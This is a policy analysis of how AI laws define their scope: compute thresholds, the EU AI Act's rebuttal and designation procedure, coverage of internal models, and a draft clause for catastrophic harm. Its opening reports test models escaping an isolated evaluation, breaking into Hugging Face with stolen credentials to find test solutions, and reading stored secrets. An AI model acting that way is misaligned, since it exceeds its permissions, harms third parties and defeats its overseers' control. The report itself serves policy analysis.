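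In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability and had tried to isolate them from the internet. The models got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), they inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold the test solutions. They broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws.

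The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. They also read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI. An OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet, and after another alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

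Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two models took part in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so a trigger based on sale or release would never have applied to it. It also had no outside users to count, and testing cyberattacks is not a use listed in Annex III. Of the triggers in this section, only developer size would have covered OpenAI's work on this model before the break-in.

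A law does not prevent accidents just by covering a developer. SB 53 was already in force, and it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their most advanced models. But a law that covers the developer can at least require it to act on warnings like those in May and June.

### Internal models under EU law

The EU's position is less clear. The Next Web points out that providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, but that these duties begin once a model is on the market. In Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article for Lawfare, the conclusion is that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. Pistillo sets out one way to get there:

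1. The Act covers AI systems that a provider puts into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
2. A model that staff can put to work usually has an interface and tools, so it is part of an AI system.
3. Recital 97 treats a general-purpose model as on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

The best counterargument is in the same recital, which excludes a company's own model from the duties if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights are not affected. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* therefore answers "generally, no" to the question of whether the Act covers models used only internally. Both readings still allow the Act to cover some internal models. Freshfields likewise lists use in internal processes among the Commission's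 examples of how a model can reach the market.

The Act also excludes systems and models made and used solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a system enters service. Pistillo reads the first exclusion narrowly, so that a model used for both research and other work would not qualify.

A model that writes much of the code for a commercial product is probably essential to that product, so the Act could well apply if the company uses the model in the EU. The Act is less likely to apply if the company uses it only in California, though Pistillo argues that it might still apply if European staff use the model's output. OpenAI's prototype did the damage, but it is harder to include because the company was testing it. The Act's exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant to keep this test isolated. EU law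 may therefore cover a useful internal model more easily than an experimental one.

### Writing a trigger for internal use

American legislators have also struggled to cover developers' internal use of AI systems. Kwon and Casper found that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would enforce its rules only when a developer released a system. California and New York mention internal use explicitly, but neither defines how much use is "extensive". Large developers send regular summaries to the state, which has no independent way of checking them.

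A drafter could define internal use by what a company lets a model do, such as changing its code or connecting to the internet. The company would know when it gave permission and could record it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no permission to be online. An internal model may also change every week and have no release date to set a deadline for an assessment. A safer law would cover the developer and require regular reports on the models it uses and those it is testing. Inspectors would still need access to the records, because customers can't complain about a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

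### Regulating harmful conduct

Some critics object to all these triggers. Waller, a researcher writing while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, argues that laws should regulate what people do to others, whatever technology they use. An employer that discriminates should be liable whether the decision came from a neural network, a spreadsheet or a prejudiced manager. Such a law needs no definition of AI. It also covers the small biology firm, and developers can't escape it by training a smaller model. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that many harmful uses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already illegal.

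Waller adds that laboratory work generally need not concern regulators until it leaves the laboratory. He writes that lawmakers ignored E = mc² until people could use the energy from nuclear fission. The Hugging Face break-in is a difficult case for this view, because the agents left the laboratory without anyone deciding to release them. Criminal laws against hacking usually require intent, and OpenAI's staff did not intend the attack. The states could respond only afterwards. The Next Web reports that fifteen told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and that Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena.

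Waller accepts preventive regulation, and cites the regulators who certify medicines and medical devices before patients are harmed. But someone has to decide which products need certification, and that requires a scope clause.

The threat of paying damages can also be too weak to make a firm careful. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that liability deters a firm less when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. If the biology firm has $20 million in assets and its model helps someone cause $2 billion in damage, the victims can recover at most 1% of their losses from the firm.

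## Combining triggers and deciding who may move the line

Compute, use, reach and developer size each miss some systems that a legislature would want to cover. A law can still rely on one of them if it only triggers a review, in which someone judges the disputed property with better evidence. The EU's rules on systemic risk work this way. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", although the first check is how many operations the training took.

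The Act targets models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission has not yet specified how to measure these capabilities, so for now a provider is obliged to notify the Commission only on the basis of training compute.

### From an estimate to a decision

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross it. This will usually be before training starts, because the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run. The notification takes little work, since it mainly has to give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the calculation. In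 *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that developers notify when they commit resources to the run. They also ask for clearer guidance on how certain developers must be of crossing the threshold.

Crossing the threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, a legal assumption that holds unless the company shows otherwise. The company can argue in its notification that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Making this case takes much more work than the notification alone. The Commission wants actual or forecast test results, and strongly advises providers to disclose details such as the model's architecture and training techniques. A company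 cannot escape the classification by promising that its model will refuse dangerous requests, because the Commission treats such safeguards as part of complying with the duties.

The company has to present its arguments when the model may not exist yet, and a forecast is weak evidence, as the dispute over Anthropic's research speed showed. But early notice gives the Commission time to prepare. If a provider could wait for final test results, it might notify the Commission only days before release.

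Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft decision and hear its reply. The duties continue in the meantime, so a company can't delay them by filing a weak case, but a company with a good case must also comply until it wins. After the Commission accepts the arguments, the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, tools and number of users. The recital on designation, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria. Autonomy causes less trouble here than in the definition of an AI system, because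 officials weigh it alongside other evidence.

| Situation | Who has to make the case | When the extra duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold, arguments rejected | Provider | From when the model meets the threshold |
| Above the threshold, arguments accepted | Provider | Until the Commission informs the provider |
| Above the threshold, provider never notified | Commission | From when the model met the threshold, with a possible fine |
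| Below the threshold, Commission designates the model | Commission | From when the Commission informs the provider |

The threshold therefore mostly determines who has to prove what. Unlike California's threshold, it does not set the outer limit of the rules. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP has no extra duties unless the Commission designates it, while a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has them unless its provider gets it excluded.

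The procedure has a gap for older models. The Commission says that "most advanced" is not a fixed level of capability, so a model that was among the best in 2025 may be ordinary by 2028. If the Commission designated a model under Annex XIII, the provider can request a reassessment after at least six months, provided it has new reasons. But the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the text as amended in 2026, contains no express procedure for a provider that notified properly but whose model has since fallen behind.

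### Has anyone used it?

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have announced any designation under the AI Act or any successful rebuttal. Reports of designations in May lack official confirmation. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* concerns a different law, under which ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine.

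Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, which should make such rumours easier to check. But the article does not require the Commission to publish the rebuttals it accepts. If those stay unpublished, competitors and researchers could see only that a model was missing from the list, and would have to guess why.

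Better evidence comes from the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law on the largest digital platforms. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it exceeds thresholds for users and for turnover or market value. The company can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate companies below the thresholds. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser should stay outside the law, although they met the thresholds. It rejected a rebuttal from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in 2024. In April 2024 the Commission designated Apple's iPadOS, which had not met the thresholds.

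Each part of the procedure can work, but some parts are much slower than others. The rebuttals took about two months, because the Digital Markets Act gives the Commission 45 working days to decide once it has the information it needs. Article 52 of the AI Act sets no such deadline. The iPadOS investigation took nearly eight months, which may be tolerable for a tablet's operating system, but a developer could release an AI model and replace it in that time.

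### The dispute over 10^25

The Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, which the legislature has authorised it to adopt without a new law. Parliament or the Council can block the delegated act by objecting, normally within three months. The Commission says in its official answers that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary", but the AI Act sets no date for deciding whether a change is needed. The Commission must, however, review the list of high-risk uses every year (European Commission, 2025).

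People have wanted to move the threshold in both directions. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that raising it would fit the EU's efforts to reduce regulatory burdens, while lowering it would recognise that DeepSeek had shown how to build strong models with less compute. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and adding a way to rebut the classification, although Article 52 already contained one. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. In October, Erben and colleagues proposed regular reviews.

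The following April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens more models were likely to cross the line within months. The Commission's reasons are unclear, but slow EU lawmaking is probably not one of them. A delegated act is quicker than a new law, and the EU passed its 2026 amendments to the AI Act in only about eight months.

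One plausible reason is that any new figure would create problems. On the forecasts described earlier, raising the threshold to 10^26 would roughly halve the number of models above it by the end of 2028. It would also free most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models from the presumption. The Commission could still designate those models, but it would have to justify each designation. Anthropic wants California to adopt 10^25, which France and Germany consider too low.

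The threshold was still 10^25 when the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and it does not appear to have changed since. Leaving it there is defensible as long as the procedure for contesting a model's classification works. The Commission takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold, so the provider of an unremarkable model at 1.5 × 10^25 should have a reasonable case. But each such provider has to prepare its own file, and the Commission has to read it.

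### Agencies, legislatures and the power to change scope

In California, only the legislature can change the threshold, and the yearly review under SB 53 just produces recommendations. This protects developers from surprises, but a recommendation to cover more efficient models could wait a year or more for a bill, which might then fail.

The vetoed SB 1047 would have given an agency more power. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have set a new compute threshold by regulation, with the approval of a nine-member board. Raising the threshold would have been effective, but lowering it would have had little effect because the statute would still have required that training cost more than $100 million. At the 2024 prices used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations cost only about $14 million, so lowering the threshold tenfold would have covered hardly any more models.

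Legislators have good reasons to be wary of such powers. A scope clause determines who can face fines, and many people think that elected representatives should make that choice. EU treaty law lets the legislature delegate only "non-essential" elements of a law. Changing the 10^25 threshold probably qualifies, because the Act fixes the criterion and the number only helps to find the models that meet it, but replacing "high-impact capabilities" with another criterion would not. In the United States, the Supreme Court told federal courts in *Loper Bright* (2024) to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so if Congress wants an agency to be able to change the threshold, it would be wise to say so explicitly.

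A regulator that can move the line will come under pressure to move it, as the French and German requests show. Keeping that power in the legislature makes changes slower and more public, but companies lobby legislators too.

Predictability matters most to a developer that has already paid for a training run. If the threshold fell from 10^25 to 3 × 10^24 halfway through the run, the developer would have duties it had not planned for. A drafter can largely solve this by applying a new threshold only to runs that begin at least six months after its publication. The new threshold would not cover some models for a while, but this is a minor drawback if the regulator can still designate the worrying ones.

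A regulator can also move the line without changing the threshold, by changing how firms count compute. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on training a model and another 3 × 10^24 on generating text to train it on. The model crosses the threshold if both amounts count, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25, but stays below it if only the first does. The Commission sets out its counting method in an annex to its guidelines, which do not bind the courts.

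A recent case about fees suggests this might be a legal weakness. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission charges the largest platforms a fee for supervising them, based partly on how many users they have. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission should have adopted its method for counting users in a delegated act, not in the individual decisions. The ruling does not apply directly to the AI Act, whose wording is different, but a careful drafter would still have the legislature specify which instrument must contain the counting rules.

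### Checking the provider's figures

The procedure starts from a number that the provider calculates. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said in 2025 that it was unclear how the Commission planned to audit that number. Inspectors who have the records can check the figure against the hardware used, as in the earlier example of Llama 3.1 405B.

Inspectors also need to check models that nobody has notified. A provider that calculates 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, honestly or not, does not notify the Commission. Providers of general-purpose models must normally document the computing resources they used and show the documents on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. But providers of free and open-source models may be exempt unless their models carry systemic risk. An open-source provider whose estimate falls just below the line may therefore avoid both the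 extra duties and the records that would help an inspector check the estimate. The AI Office can still ask questions, but the answers may be less detailed.

Capability claims are harder to check than compute. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could not determine how much the company's progress had sped up. An official assessing a rebuttal would have the easier task of judging whether one model matches the best ones, but would depend heavily on tests that the provider chose and ran.

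In November 2026 three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. Uuk (2026) summarises the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

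The legal powers for this exist. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help expose false compute figures, because the engineers who ran the training know the real ones.

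Staff are the more obvious shortage. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. Suppose that 20 providers a year contested their classification, and that each case took two evaluators three months. The cases would take up ten person-years of work annually, more than a quarter of the unit's capacity, before anyone had tested a model below the threshold or investigated an incident. This hypothetical workload shows why a threshold that covers many ordinary models burdens the regulator as well as the firms. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

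Outside evaluators could help. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* page describes an AI Office workshop on what qualifications they should have and how independent they should be. It will be hard to find independent evaluators if the few people who can test advanced models also want contracts or jobs with the companies that make them.

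### Drafting choices in order

A drafter who wants to combine triggers can take the decisions in this order, because each one depends on those before it.

1. **The aim.** The statute should name the property that worries the legislature, even if experts dispute it. An aim such as "among the most advanced models" keeps the number of covered models manageable, but it releases a dangerous model once others overtake it. If the concern is a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, the aim should name that danger.
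2. **The first filter.** This should be a fact that the firm knows early and an inspector can check. If the drafter uses two facts, joining them with "or" catches more systems, while joining them with "and" lets a firm escape by avoiding either one. Crossing the filter should at first require only a notification and some test results.
3. **The way out.** The firm should have to prove its case, and should be able to try again when it has a finished model to test. The regulator needs a deadline. If the deadline passes without a decision, the firm should stay covered, because otherwise an understaffed agency would release models by failing to answer.
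4. **The way in.** The regulator should be able to designate a system below the filter, after giving reasons and hearing the firm. It cannot do this without evidence, so firms somewhat below the line should have to keep basic records of their compute and tests, including firms that publish their models openly.
5. **The review date.** A fixed date is better than "when necessary", and the regulator should have to publish its reasons even if it changes nothing. The legislature can limit the power, for example by allowing the agency to move the threshold by no more than a factor of ten between reviews.
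6. **Who verifies.** The law should give a named body access to training records and the right to run its own tests. It should also provide the money, perhaps through a fee on covered developers like the one that large platforms pay. If the legislature will fund only a small team, the drafter should return to the second choice and pick a filter that produces fewer cases.

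## Competing clauses tested on eight systems

Running several clauses on the same systems shows where they disagree and which ones a developer could easily avoid. The example below is an illustration. The systems are invented, although some of the training figures resemble those of real models:

- **Loan spreadsheet.** A bank employee wrote a formula that refuses a personal loan if repayments would exceed a third of the applicant's income. The refusals go out automatically.
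- **Applicant ranker.** A logistic regression, fitted to past hiring records, ranks job applicants, and a recruiter approves the ranking.
- **Smaller language model.** Its training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and its provider sells it as an assistant for any office task, including recruitment.
- **Larger language model.** Its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and its provider sells it in the same way.
- **Biology model.** It learned from DNA, generates DNA sequences and took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train.
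- **Companion chatbot.** Its maker built it on another company's model, which has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens (7.2 × 10^23 FLOP).
- **Driver assistance.** Neural networks steer and brake the car, but the manufacturer sells the system as Level 2, so the driver must watch the road.
- **Internal model.** Its training took 8 × 10^25 FLOP. A firm with $10 billion in revenue uses it only among its own staff, to write code and run experiments.

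Each clause is tested as if it were the entire scope clause of a law. The clause "replaces human decisions" uses the wording of California's privacy rules, which apply to "a significant decision concerning a consumer" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025). The list of uses is Annex III of the EU AI Act, and the last clause comes from California's SB 53. The EU definition applies to systems rather than models, so the example assumes each model has an interface.

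| System | EU definition of an AI system | Replaces human decisions | Is sentient | 10^23 FLOP and generates language, images or video | List of uses | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan spreadsheet | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Applicant ranker | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
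| Smaller language model | Covered | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Larger language model | Covered | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Biology model | Covered | Not covered | Cannot be determined | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Companion chatbot | Covered | Not covered | Cannot be determined | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
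| Driver assistance | Covered | Not covered | Cannot be determined | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Internal model | Covered | Not covered | Cannot be determined | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

All ten undetermined answers come from the first three clauses, which depend on what a system is or whether it replaces a person. The other three clauses always give a definite answer, but not necessarily an accurate one. The clause with the highest compute threshold covers none of the eight systems.

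### The surprising answers

The EU definition excludes the loan spreadsheet because a person wrote its only rule, but California's wording covers it because nobody reviews the refusals. After the state's privacy agency, the CPPA, removed references to AI from its rules, one commenter feared that companies would claim an exemption by calling their algorithms AI. The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decisions. This scope suits a law about lending, since a refused borrower is no better off when an employee wrote the rule.

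The list of uses also covers the spreadsheet, but only because this test applies the list without a definition of an AI system. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system must meet the Act's definition of an AI system before its use can make it high-risk. The Act's own list would therefore not cover the spreadsheet, and it is uncertain whether it would cover the applicant ranker.

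Whether the ranker is covered is uncertain for two separate reasons. It is unresolved whether the EU definition includes logistic regression. Under California's wording, the technique doesn't matter, and coverage depends on how carefully the recruiter works.

The list of uses avoids both problems. One of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system is almost the same product, a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters who can override it. According to the Commission's draft, a human reviewer cannot change the provider's intended purpose for a system. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is minor enough for an exemption.

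Every clause classifies the two language models the same way, although one took six times as much compute to train as the other. Training each took between 10^23 and 10^26 floating-point operations, so neither compute clause separates them, but the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 would. Whether the models replace human decisions depends on how each customer uses them, which the provider may never find out.

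The biology model took nearly three times as much compute as the model behind the companion chatbot, yet the 10^23 clause covers only the chatbot's model. The ability to generate language is a reasonable sign of generality, but it is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone design a virus.

Even where the 10^23 clause covers the chatbot's model, the duties under EU law would fall mainly on the company that trained the model. The chatbot's maker designs its personality and sells it to lonely people, but under the one-third rule it would become a provider of the model only if its own training used more than 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the equivalent of training on about 5 trillion tokens. It would normally use far less. The chatbot is also not on the list of uses unless it infers users' emotions from their faces or voices.

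Driver assistance is missing from the list of uses because the EU deals with it elsewhere. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) includes vehicles among the products whose safety components can be high-risk, but the Act leaves most of the detailed requirements for cars to vehicle legislation. California's privacy wording does not cover the system because steering is not a decision about someone's loan or job.

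The internal model is the most worrying omission from the 10^26 clause. Its owner has 20 times the required revenue, but the model is 20% short of the compute threshold. If the same firm had trained another model above 10^26 FLOP, it would count as a large frontier developer, but the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) would still require it to assess internal use only of its "frontier models", which do not include this one. The law counts later training towards the total, so another 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring the model within its scope.

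For sentience, the spreadsheet and the regression are easy cases, because none of the main scientific theories gives a reason to suspect that such simple calculations feel anything. The biology model and the driver-assistance system are harder to rule out. Neither talks about feelings, but such talk is poor evidence of sentience even in a chatbot, so its absence is poor evidence that another neural network feels nothing. Ohio's bill would declare all eight systems nonsentient without anyone examining them.

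### One cheap change for each developer

Now suppose that each developer or user makes one inexpensive change that leaves the risk the same, or nearly so.

| System | Cheap change | Answer that flips |
|---|---|---|
| Loan spreadsheet | An employee reviews each refusal and agrees 99% of the time | Replaces human decisions: covered → not covered |
| Applicant ranker | The vendor calls the ranking "CV organisation" | None |
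| Smaller language model | The provider excludes all listed uses from its materials | List of uses: covered → not covered |
| Larger language model | The provider makes the same exclusion | List of uses: covered → not covered |
| Biology model | The developer calls it a research tool | None |
| Companion chatbot | Its maker trains it to deny having feelings | Is sentient: cannot be determined → not covered, if officials believe its answers |
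| Driver assistance | The manufacturer adds another warning to watch the road | None |
| Internal model | The firm calls it a prototype | None |

The bank's change takes its software outside the law only if the employee's review meets California's three requirements for human involvement. If it does and she reverses 10 of 1,000 refusals, those ten applicants are better off, but the other 990 are still refused and lose the law's protection. The list of uses would still cover the software because its purpose has not changed.

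Renaming the ranker does not help its vendor, because under its draft guidelines the European Commission would exempt a tool that only organises information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search, but not one that ranks the applicants.

The language-model providers would need to do more than add a sentence to their terms of service, but rewriting a website and some manuals costs much less than redesigning a model. Anyone could still paste in CVs afterwards and ask the model to rank them.

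Some of the answers in the table would be different if the developer had chosen a different change. For example, the applicant ranker's vendor could try to take it outside the EU definition by having an analyst set the numbers by hand. The driver-assistance system's current description would already exclude it from a law limited to Levels 3 to 5. Changing the paperwork doesn't affect the result under either compute clause, but a developer can get below a threshold by training more efficiently.

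### A combined clause for catastrophic harm

The choice of clause depends on the aim. The draft below is for a legislature that wants to find models that could contribute to a catastrophe, including models that nobody outside the developer uses. Its figures for deaths, injuries and damage come from California's definition of catastrophic risk. The draft selects models by compute, but allows harmless models to be exempted and dangerous models that the compute filter misses to be added.

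> **1. Purpose.** This Act concerns computer models that are trained on data and could materially contribute to a single incident causing death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage ("catastrophic harm").
>
> **2. Notification.** A developer must notify the Agency before training a model if it expects the training to use:
> (a) more than 10^25 operations; or
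> (b) more than 10^23 operations, where most of the training data are biological sequences.
> A developer that later learns that the training will meet (a) or (b) must notify the Agency within 14 days.
>
> **3. Counting.** The count of operations includes all training of the model and of any earlier model whose parameters it reuses.
>
> **4. Descriptions and approval.** Coverage does not depend on whether the developer releases the model, how it describes the model's purpose or whether a person approves the model's outputs.
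>
> **5. Testing.** Before using or releasing a notified model for any purpose other than testing, the developer must test whether it could materially contribute to catastrophic harm and send the Agency the results.
>
> **6. Exemption.** The Agency must exempt a notified model from further duties if the developer shows that, without its safeguards, the model could not materially contribute to catastrophic harm. The Agency must decide within 60 days of receiving the developer's evidence. The duties continue unless it grants the exemption.
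>
> **7. Designation.** The Agency may apply this Act to any other model that could materially contribute to catastrophic harm, after giving reasons and hearing the developer. A developer must keep training records and test results for any model that exceeds one-tenth of the relevant number in section 2.
>
> **8. Review and inspection.** Each year the Agency must publish a review of the numbers in section 2. It may raise or lower either number by a factor of up to ten, for training that begins at least six months later. It may inspect training records and run its own tests.

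The draft does not need to define AI, because its threshold of 10^25 training operations already excludes software such as a loan spreadsheet. It also leaves out revenue, since a small firm can have a dangerous model. The lower threshold for biology comes from the revoked US executive order.

Of the eight systems, the draft covers the larger language model, the biology model and the internal model. It requires the smaller language model's developer only to keep records. It excludes the loan spreadsheet, applicant ranker, companion chatbot and driver-assistance system, which is right for this aim even though each can do other kinds of harm. None of the easy changes in the table alters these results.

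### What the combined clause still gets wrong

The larger language model may not need regulation. Its compute would have been impressive in 2024, but many newer models are more capable. Its developer would still have to test it and wait for a decision. The biology model may also be harmless, for example if it covers only plants, and a university laboratory might struggle to pay for the tests.

Leaving out the smaller language model could be the more serious mistake. With enough inference compute, it might match a model trained with a hundred times as much compute. The Agency could designate it, but only after finding evidence of the danger. The draft requires its developer to keep any test results it has, but not to run any tests.

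A firm could also take the model behind the companion chatbot and train it further on virus genomes. Total training compute would stay close to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and most of the training data would still be ordinary text, so neither filter would catch the model. It would also fall below the threshold for keeping records. Deleting the word "most" would catch this firm, but it could also catch many ordinary language models whose training data include a few genetic sequences.

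Section 3 also misses a small model that learns from the internal model's answers without reusing its parameters. The European Commission's counting method has the same gap, and closing it would also cover many harmless small models.

The draft also leaves in place the disputed judgement about what a model could do. The developer has to make the case for exempting a model above the filter, and the Agency has to make the case for designating one below it, so when there is doubt, models above the filter stay covered and models below it stay out.

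Finally, testing before use comes too late if the test itself causes the harm, as in the Hugging Face break-in. A legislature could deal with this by attaching security duties to the notification, before training begins.

### How a different aim changes the choice

If the legislature instead wants to protect people from unfair decisions about loans and jobs, the combined clause is useless. Suppose the applicant ranker has 50 weights and was trained on 100 passes through 10,000 past applications. By the usual formula, its training took about 3 × 10^8 operations, which a phone could do in less than a second. Any compute threshold low enough to include the ranker would also include almost all software.

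A better clause for this aim would be:

> This Act applies to a business that uses software to score, rank or refuse people for a loan or a job, whether or not the software uses AI and whether or not a person makes the final decision.

This clause covers the bank with the spreadsheet and the employer with the applicant ranker. It also covers a customer who uses either language model to rank applicants, but not the model's developer. Adding an approving human or renaming the software would not change who is covered. The clause would also cover a manager who uses a spreadsheet to average interview scores, so the basic duties should be light. It would be hard to enforce against someone who does not realise that an AI agent has sorted job applications while tidying an inbox.

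A law about emotional dependence on chatbots would need a different trigger, such as human-like conversation that sustains a relationship. That would cover the companion chatbot and perhaps the general assistants. A road-safety law could cover any system that both steers and controls speed, regardless of who must monitor the road or whether the system is labelled Level 2. None of the six clauses would work for a law meant to protect AI systems from suffering. Sentience is the right property, but nobody can test for it, and neither compute nor use is a good proxy.

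A legislature with several of these aims can put several scope clauses in one act, but each clause should have its own duties. Otherwise, a bank might have to test its loan spreadsheet for the ability to help make biological weapons.
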